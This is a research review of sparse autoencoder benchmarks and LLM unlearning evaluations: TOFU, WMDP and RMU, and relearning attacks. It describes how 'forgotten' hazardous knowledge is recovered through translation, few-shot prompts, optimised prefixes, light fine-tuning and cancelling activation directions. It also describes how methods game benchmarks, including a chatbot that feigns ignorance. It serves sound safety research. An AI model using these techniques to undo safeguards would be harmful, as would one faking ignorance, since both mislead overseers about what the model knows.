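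TPP and SCR scores both fell during training for all four SAEs when the tests switched off 50 latents or more. At its standard setting of ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin calls the implication that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one "clearly incorrect".

The fall alone doesn't show that the metric is unreliable, because the SAEs themselves may have got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had earlier shown that training can move an SAE away from the right features when it allows too few active latents, and they estimated that one layer of this model needs around 200. But for the same four SAEs, TPP rose when the test switched off ten latents and fell when it switched off 50. The SAEs' quality cannot have both risen and fallen, so at least one of those settings is misleading.

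Chanin also compared the spread between the four SAEs' average scores with the jitter from one snapshot to the next. The spread was 14 times the jitter for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 times for probing on 113 datasets, 3 to 4 times for probing on five datasets, and 1.8 times for the explanation score. He writes that at ratios below about 2, picking a winner from a single snapshot is roughly a coin flip.

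These SAEs were meant to be easy to tell apart, but researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested groups of latents (one to four) each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds and calculated 34 scores for every SAE, counting different settings of the same test separately. He then measured how much of each score's variance came from the choice of variant.

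Only seven of the 34 scores passed a threshold that random noise would pass less than once in 1,000 tries. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three were RAVEL's overall score and the scores for probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five.

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, each of the three training seeds produced a different best variant. If the best of the four variants were random, this would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, so Chanin presents the nine as an illustration and not as separate evidence. The experiment does show that a researcher who trained each variant once and reported the best score would often be reporting a result of chance. It doesn't prove that those metrics are bad, because the four variants may be equally good,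 in which case even a perfect metric would have no consistent winner.

Different metrics agreed reasonably well on how to rank the four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the similar SAEs, the average was 0.08. Sparse probing on five datasets gave conflicting rankings depending on whether it used one latent or ten, with a correlation of −0.4 between the two.

### Artificial data with 16,384 known features

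To check whether the benchmarks track true quality, Chanin used artificial activations, which let him compute the quality of each SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had introduced a standard set of these because earlier sets were small and each paper made its own.

Their artificial model has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make an activation, the program picks which features are active, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths. About 34 features are active at a time. A few are far more common than the rest, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of all the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent exclude one another, so "dog" and "bird" cannot both be active at once.

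Two scores compare an SAE with the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' decoder directions match the features. It pairs each direction with a different feature to get the best overall match, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times by treating each one as a detector for the feature closest to it. If a feature is active 100 times and its latent is active 120 times, 80 of them correctly, F1 is 2 × 80 / (120 + 100) = 0.73.

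The highest F1 was only about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed even better but recovered the features less well. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was available.

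All this assumes that features are directions that add together, which may not hold for every concept in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum test because, they argue, an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

### How the benchmarks did when the answer was known

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on real models. He also built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common features. He recreated three of the benchmarks with artificial tasks, such as deciding whether feature 1,347 is active. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and MCC across the trained SAEs.

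| Benchmark | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for combinations of features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents off) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents off) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the directions fairly well, but its scores saturate near the maximum. When it used 16 latents to detect single features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

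At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with MCC and correlated negatively with F1 (−0.69). Its correlation with MCC was higher when the tasks concerned rare features for which the SAEs had no latents, where TPP should have detected nothing.

The evidence against SCR at its standard setting is more mixed. Its correlation of 0.65 is about as good as that of sparse probing, but it also ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin reports that the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when he changed the artificial data. Each of those figures comes from only five SAEs, too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the perfect SAE's poor ranking is the stronger evidence. When 100 or more latents were turned off, better SAEs tended to score worse.

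Chanin could not run the explanation score or RAVEL on this data, because the explanation score needs text to describe and RAVEL needs a language model to edit. Both metrics are repeatable, but nobody has checked them against known features at this scale.

He also damaged a real SAE on purpose. In one version he shuffled the decoder, so each latent had another latent's direction. In another he randomized the weights but kept the sparsity the same.

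| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing on 113 datasets held up best in the audit. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets, which averages out the quirks of each, and the tuning of probes on data held out from training. But the SAE with shuffled directions scored as well as the original on this benchmark, so the benchmark is a poor guide for steering a model or editing its knowledge. Of the scores that fell when Chanin shuffled the directions, only RAVEL's overall score was steady from run to run.

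### What changed after the audit

The audit weakens Karvonen and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of SAEBench's eight measures, because two of the five were SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs still led on the other three (sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption) and also did best on the artificial data. However, that data contains many hierarchies of features, which Matryoshka SAEs were designed to handle.

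According to its package page, *SAE Bench*, the SAEBench software already offered the 113-dataset version of probing, alongside SCR and TPP, before the audit. Later papers still use the rejected scores. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains SCR as a score where higher means a better SAE, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses both SCR and TPP, switching off between 2 and 100 latents.

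In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin, replace the encoder with a step-by-step search in which latents compete to explain each activation. They tested the method on SynthSAEBench and on two real-model tests, the 113 probing datasets and RAVEL. They report that it beat the other SAEs on both real-model tests. With 524,000 latents, it matched the probing score of the Gemma Scope SAEs after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion.

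Better statistics would not fix the problem that Zhang and Wang (2026) raise in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Most benchmarks weight every latent equally, although some latents contribute much more than others. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of all the activity on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so an average over all latents can make an SAE look more interpretable than it is in use. Zhang and Wang propose weighting explanation scores by each latent's share of the activity. They also want an SAE's latents to cover everything the model represents, and they return to reconstruction to measure this.

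## What does a low score on an unlearning benchmark show?

A low score shows that a model failed to give the right answers to one set of questions in one format. The model may have lost the knowledge, but it may also produce nonsense or a refusal whenever it recognises the subject, and both get the same score on most benchmarks. In 2024, two groups showed that small changes to the questions could distinguish lost knowledge from these other failures. Translating the questions sometimes brought right answers back, and mentioning the forbidden subject in passing made models fail questions about something else.

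### What the model should be like afterwards

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to similar effect, and heuristic unlearning aims only for a model that will not produce the unwanted content. The paper classes the work on hazardous knowledge as heuristic unlearning.

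For exact and approximate unlearning, the standard is the score of a model that was never trained on the data. That model still scores above zero, because it can write fluent sentences and sometimes guesses correctly. An unlearned model that scores below this standard has not forgotten more thoroughly. Heuristic unlearning has no such standard, so any drop in score can look like progress.

### Harry Potter and two hundred invented authors

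*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Before unlearning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Afterwards it wrote "a talking cat and a dragon". GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 300 such prompts from 0 to 5, and standard benchmarks measured its other abilities.

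This test has no reference model, and a model can pass it by pretending not to know something. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which tries simple measures such as filters, describes a chatbot that passes by claiming never to have heard of Hagrid's magical creatures. Eldan and Russinovich's model also kept more knowledge than its score suggested. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model named J.K. Rowling's novels when asked in Russian who Harry Potter is.

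Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a benchmark whose reference model takes little compute to train. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then trained a model on all of them. Unlearning methods have to make this model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Researchers compare the result with the reference model, which was trained only on the remaining authors.

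They compare the two models with a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25. A model never trained on facts about the author should give them more similar probabilities. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios and the reference model's could come from the same distribution. Its p-value is the benchmark's "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models. A second score, model utility, combines nine measures on other questions so that one very low measure pulls down the overall score.

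All four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors. Some reached it when there were more authors to forget, but only by ruining the model, and one answer about an author's career ended in "running running running". The pair of scores, forget quality and model utility, measured both failures, as intended.

Forget quality is easier to raise when a model has fewer authors to forget. Two authors come with only 40 questions, so the test reaches significance only if the two cumulative distributions differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere. With 400 questions, a gap of about 10 points is enough. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. It also checks the answers that models write about larger groups of forgotten authors, which is more informative.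 Its method's answers overlapped with the true ones by an amount closest to the reference model's, while rival methods' answers overlapped far less because they were mostly nonsense.

MUSE, another 2024 benchmark, also uses a reference model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) follows MUSE in comparing unlearned models with ICLM-7B, which was not trained on the Harry Potter series.

### WMDP and the method built for it

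Hazardous knowledge is spread over a huge body of text, so it is hard to train a reference model that lacks it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead wrote 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Unlearning should lower accuracy on these questions but not on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

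Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. The first claim is reasonable for an unaltered model, but it is weaker after unlearning, when researchers have chosen the method and its settings because they lower the score.

The paper also introduced a method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains the model on two collections of text, a forget set of biology papers and computer-security documents and a retain set of Wikipedia text. Let a be the original model's activations for a token at one layer, and a′ the activations of the model during the new training. The loss for each kind of text is

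forget loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖²

and training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, each averaged over tokens. Here u is a random direction of length 1 that stays the same throughout, c is a number that sets how far to push, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers. If c·u is (6, 8) and a hazardous token has activations (1, 2), the forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61, and training moves the activations towards (6, 8), whatever the token means. If an ordinary token's activations have moved from (3, 1) to (3.5, 1), the retain loss is 0.25, and training pulls them back towards (3, 1). The later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal on hazardous text and a normal signal on other text.

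Neither loss refers to specific facts, so a model can satisfy both by recognising hazardous text and scrambling its activations on that text. Li and colleagues themselves remark that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

RMU's scores were nonetheless far better than those of earlier methods. On the model Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An older method, SCRUB, lowered the biology score to 43.8% but cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU did remove some harmless knowledge, and scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

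### What 31% is compatible with

A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among four options has an expected accuracy of

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 63.7% gives k = 0.387/0.75, or 52%, and a score of 31.2% gives 8%. The table shows k, in per cent, for all of RMU's published results.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers known before | Answers known after |
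|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 52 | 8 |
| Zephyr-7B, cyber | 44.0 | 28.2 | 25 | 4 |
| Yi-34B, biology | 75.3 | 30.7 | 67 | 8 |
| Yi-34B, cyber | 49.7 | 29.0 | 33 | 5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 74.8 | 34.0 | 66 | 12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, cyber | 52.0 | 30.8 | 36 | 8 |

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could always rule out two of the four options and then guessed would score 50% without being sure of any answer.

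A bigger problem is that a model could score 31% without forgetting anything. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer, even if it rates other text more probable. If the model's activations are scrambled, the top letter is close to arbitrary, and the model scores about 25% however much knowledge it retains. If Zephyr-7B forgot nothing but its activations were scrambled on 84% of the biology questions, it would score 0.84 × 25 + 0.16 × 63.7, or about 31%.

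Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations to pick the right answer, but the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also searched automatically for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. Neither result rules out hidden knowledge, since a linear probe misses information in other forms and the search covered only two questions. The gibberish suggests that the knowledge was hidden, because a model that had never been trained on virology would answer fluently and wrongly. Others later recovered most of the lost accuracy by training such models a little further.

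### Small changes to the questions

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024. In 82% of them, the evaluation had one set of questions the model should fail and another it should pass, and TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31%. The benchmarks' designers had warned against relying on them too much, but several papers reported results only on WMDP.

Thaker and colleagues used only ordinary English questions on each benchmark's subject, without trying to trick the model. For TOFU, they put two questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should still know. The reference model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors replied that it couldn't help. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and then corrupts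 them, misclassified the prompt as permitted and answered both questions. Across the whole test, however, the two methods tended to refuse both questions, so their performance on the authors they should have kept dropped sharply.

For WMDP, the researchers left the hazardous questions unchanged but replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2". This should not matter to anyone who knows the right answer. In college biology, the original Zephyr-7B lost only 2 points, while the RMU version lost 20. Over all of MMLU, the original lost 12 points and the RMU version lost 27, which left the RMU version close to guessing. The loss function would lead one to expect this result if RMU had taught the model to react to a subject. The result also means that RMU's steady MMLU score depended partly on most of the test containing no virus names.

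Some methods got good scores by exploiting the form of the questions. Every question-and-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the forgotten names and refuses if it finds one. It refused at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others. It would not pass TOFU's forget quality test, however, since a fixed refusal gives no meaningful truth ratio. ECO's designers trained its WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the hazardous texts supplied for training. The testing software puts the subject's name at the top of each question, and many MMLU subjects begin with "college", which no WMDP subject does. Without that opening line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. A classifier trained on WMDP questions held out from the test could still do reasonably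 well, so the general approach may be sound.

Thaker and colleagues recommend testing on held-out questions in unfamiliar formats and stating clearly which attacks a method should resist. They would also keep the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call the rest censorship or alignment.

### When a silent model starts to answer

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU by changing the hazardous questions. LLMU trains a model to make harmful text less probable while keeping its predictions on other text. Accuracy rose more than tenfold only when they translated the questions, and only with LLMU on Llama-3-8B. Five worked examples in the prompt raised it at most about 3.5-fold, although they write in the abstract that five examples or a simple rewording can raise accuracy more than tenfold.

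Unlike Li and colleagues, Doshi and Stickland counted a reply as wrong if the model did not choose a letter. They also report accuracy on only the questions where it chose one. Dividing the overall accuracy by this second figure gives the share of questions the model answered. The table shows some of their results, in per cent, before and after the change that helped most. "General biology" is a set of MMLU questions for models trained to forget biology as a whole.

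| Unlearned model and test | Change to the prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama LLMU, WMDP biology | translated into Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| Llama LLMU, WMDP cyber | translated into Farsi | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama LLMU, general biology | five chemistry examples | 11.7 → 39.6 | 20 → 62 | 57.2 → 64.3 |
| Llama RMU, general biology | five jurisprudence examples | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 34.2 → 42.4 |
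| Zephyr RMU, WMDP biology | five law examples | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 |

The enormous rises come mostly from the model answering more often. Accuracy on the Farsi questions rose almost eighteenfold but was still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The last column is better evidence of what the model knows. After LLMU, Llama was right about half the time or more when it picked a letter, so it had clearly kept a good deal of knowledge, although it may have answered mainly the easier questions. For RMU on Zephyr, the five examples produced more answers but not more accurate ones, so that rise could be largely guessing. On the WMDP questions, no change of prompt recovered anything useful from Llama after RMU.

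The worked examples about law and jurisprudence cannot have taught the model any biology, so any above-chance accuracy on the biology questions that followed came from knowledge it already had.

Doshi and Stickland's selection of models also favored ones that didn't answer. They adjusted each method until accuracy on the forbidden questions was below 20%, while keeping general scores acceptable. A model that had forgotten everything but always picked a letter would score 25% and fail this requirement.

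### What later evaluations changed

Feng and colleagues found that whether a model appears to have unlearned something can depend on how its multiple-choice answers are read. An evaluator can check which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the answer texts, or let the model write freely. On WMDP biology, an automatically optimised 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% by the first method, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. A letter score may therefore overstate what an attack has recovered, though it can also understate what a model still knows.

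They also question whether such prefixes uncover knowledge or supply it. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to encode the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions. But the researchers who first used such a prefix had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how it could have picked up the other answers. In their own test, Feng and colleagues optimised a prefix on a small model that had memorised the benchmark. The prefix then raised the score of the original version of that model, which had never undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried information about the answers, or it may have made the model better at the format.

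Invented data can also contain clues. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained a model on some of them. The model then did better on questions it had not seen, although each author's life is supposed to be independent of the others. A model that has learned the patterns can evidently guess more than a quarter of the answers, so 25% is not always the right score to expect from a model that doesn't know the facts.

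They recommend that evaluators limit how much information a test can add to the model and report results in several formats side by side. Similarly, *Harry Potter is Still Here!* supplements fixed questions with an automated search for prompts and reports the share of queries for which the search elicits at least one correct reference to the books.

Papers on new methods have been slower to change. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's "de facto testbed". *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU partly on Zephyr-7B, the model Li and colleagues used in their original tests. It measures forgetting as a drop in multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP and uses MMLU to check the model's other abilities.

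## What happened when unlearned models were trained again?

Much of the lost accuracy usually came back. In 2024, three groups gave unlearned language models a little more training, mostly on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. Scores on hazardous biology often returned most of the way to their original level. Most likely, the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge and left it in the weights. But retraining can also teach a model new facts, or restore its ability to pick the right multiple-choice answer without restoring its ability to explain it, so some recovered scores are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

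### How a relearning test works

In a relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model a little further and then test it again on the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. This matters in practice because anyone who can download a model's weights can train it, and some companies let customers fine-tune models that they cannot download. The test can also help show whether unlearning removed a fact from the weights. If a model regains the fact after training that would not teach it to a model that had never learned it, the fact was probably still in the weights.

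A simple summary is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

recovery = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model gets 64% of the questions right before unlearning, 31% afterwards and 60% after retraining. The recovery is (60 − 31) / (64 − 31) = 29/33, or 88%.

Recovery can mislead when two methods have different accuracies before retraining. If another method only lowers accuracy from 64% to 45%, and retraining also brings it to 60%, its recovery is 15/19, or 79%. The second method looks more robust, but an attacker ends up with a model that is just as accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about the difference between accuracy before and after retraining. It matches methods at nearly identical accuracy before retraining and compares their accuracy afterwards.

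The retraining data must not contain the tested answers, because otherwise a correct answer shows only that the model can learn. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier test for retraining a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asking questions the books answer, such as who Harry's friends are. Leaving out the literal answers may not be enough, because some facts make others easier to guess.

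### Retraining on related text without the answers

Hu and colleagues tested relearning on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, on TOFU's invented authors and on Harry Potter. For WMDP, they retrained two unlearned models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, on general background text about the subjects of some questions, after removing passages that answered the questions. They then asked the models 70 questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B had averaged 5.92 before unlearning.

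| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forbidden text less probable | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on text to keep | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| NPO, which treats the forbidden text as answers to avoid | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

These figures come from unlearning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers found this kind of unlearning easier to undo, but scores also returned close to the original level when unlearning had changed all the weights.

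The rise in accuracy depended on the text used for retraining. On multiple-choice questions, a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 24.7% without retraining and 25.1% after retraining on gibberish, both close to guessing. It scored 47.8% after retraining on relevant background text, or 43.8% if that text was in German. These results don't rule out that the background text taught the model something, because nobody had a version of Zephyr-7B that had never read about these subjects to compare it with.

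TOFU allows a stricter test. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on the whole benchmark and then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of its invented authors. They retrained the model on text that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked it for the others. One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Before retraining, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". After retraining on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it named "Le Petit Sultan" again.

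The success rate was above 70% after light unlearning and lower after more unlearning. In one comparison it peaked at 40% and fell to 20% with longer retraining, as the model began to copy phrases from the retraining text. A Phi-1.5 model that had never seen TOFU named none of the missing titles after retraining on the same text, so the unlearned model must have kept them rather than learned them from that text.

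The researchers also used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter. They then retrained the model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and asked it questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. The unlearned model had answered one of them with "Emily". The retrained model gave the right name, again with success rates above 70% after light unlearning. Longer retraining could lead to wrong answers, such as "Dolores Umbridge" for the same question.

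In another experiment, a version of Llama-2-7B memorised passages from one of the books and then unlearned them. Retraining it on general facts about the main characters made it reproduce the passages much more closely. Training an ordinary Llama-2-7B on the same facts did not have this effect. The overlap between its output and the passages was 0.145 before and 0.141 after, on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

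#### Why related text might bring knowledge back

Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each forbidden word less probable but leaves the associations between words in place. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark". They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The longest retraining brought the pair back in 100% of the test lists when it had appeared seven times in the original data, 97% when it had appeared five times, 23% for three times and 0% for once. The strength of the old association therefore determined whether "Mark" returned.

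*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure is a hidden cause of such recoveries. The gibberish control cannot show whether this is right, because gibberish lacks both a relevant subject and normal sentences.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger first define removal in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different had the other year been correct. The weights and the answer then have no mutual information.

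Nobody can calculate how much of the unlearned information a real model still holds, so researchers estimate it by retraining. They divide the facts the model was meant to forget into five parts, retrain on four of them (628 questions) and test on the fifth (157 questions). The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't reveal the others. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help work out when Pac-Man came out. Since the unlearning covered all five parts, retraining on four may undo whatever was hiding the fifth.

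Some WMDP questions concerned the same fact or tested the same skill, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260. They also used questions from MMLU, questions about the years of twentieth-century events, and questions about the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

The experiments, mainly on Llama 3 8B, tested gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Unlearning used ordinary prose, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. On the three kinds of fact that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge.

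Deeb and Roger's 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it differs from the recovery defined above. If the original model scores 64%, a rate of 88% means that the unlearned model reaches about 56%. If unlearning had lowered its accuracy to 31%, it has regained 77% of the loss. A model that gained nothing from retraining would still have a rate of 31/64, or 48%. An advantage of their ratio is that both models practise the question format, so the practice should not count as recovery.

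They also report the best result from six learning rates and six lengths of training, which favours lucky scores. They estimate the uncertainty from the number of questions at about 5.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain rises back to near the original accuracy.

Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one experiment, RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on questions the model should still have been able to answer fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after retraining. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not fully explain why the methods failed.

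#### The invented birthdays

For birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong answers were below 35%. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its highest score was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate is little better than that baseline. These two methods seem to have removed most of the information, or at least hidden it from this test.

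The researchers suspect that a model stores facts from fine-tuning more superficially than facts from its original training, which would make them easier to remove. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning methods look more robust than they would be on hazardous knowledge. But the researchers tested only one such dataset.

An earlier version of the experiment had the opposite result, and retraining brought the information back after every method. In that version, a few of the invented names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery for gradient difference and wrong answers disappeared.

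Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays while freezing the first half, so the layers that held the facts could not change. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on the others from the same group raised it to 83%. By the formula above, that is a recovery of 76%, so the test missed some of the knowledge even though the model still held all of it.

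### Unlearning compared with safety training

Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training is not expected to remove what a model knows, so it shows what hidden knowledge looks like in a relearning test. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the unlearning methods RMU and NPO with DPO, a common form of safety training, which they used to make Zephyr-7B refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the recovery in brackets.

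| Method | Before retraining | After 10 examples from the retain set | After 5 examples from the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 (92%) | 62.4 (94%) |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 (66%) | 47.4 (51%) |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9 | 57.0 (80%) | 57.3 (81%) |

RMU, which the researchers regarded as the best unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo than safety training. The retain set covers subjects the model should still know, such as general biology, and doesn't overlap with the forget set. The paper calls this data unrelated, which is a little strong because the test also covers biology, but ten examples could hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions. After training on 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models fully regained their scores.

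Some of the evidence required no retraining. The researchers compared the activations of the original and unlearned models and cancelled the directions in which they differed. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original, while the NPO model reached 45.1% and the DPO model 50.7%. The weights had not changed, so the knowledge was probably still in them. The directions themselves are unlikely to have carried the answers to so many questions.

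RMU looked better than safety training with DPO on a test that reads a model's preferred answer from its intermediate layers. The best layer gave 31.8% for RMU and 48.2% for DPO. Li and colleagues' linear probes had also found little in RMU models. But RMU scrambles the activations, so a method that reads them will find little even when the weights still contain the facts, which made the probes' low scores as misleading as the benchmark's.

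Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods, like safety training, mainly obscure knowledge. They see "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO, which was generally the hardest method to reverse. But NPO also lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. Some of NPO's resistance may therefore come from general damage to the model.

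### When retraining teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues accept that unlearned models often regain their scores but question what this proves. In their experiment, Phi-1.5 learned to guess unseen answers to multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have remembered the answers. An evaluator who retrained an unlearned model on some of these questions might mistake the improved guessing for recovered knowledge.

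The objection applies less to the TOFU test by Hu and colleagues, which required the exact title of a book. A title is much harder to guess than one of four options, and their ignorant Phi-1.5 scored 0%. Feng and colleagues also cite the 62.4% that RMU reached after training on five examples, which they say came from the retain set. Łucki and colleagues took those examples from the forget set, which is more likely to teach the model the answers, but they got almost the same score with ten examples from the retain set.

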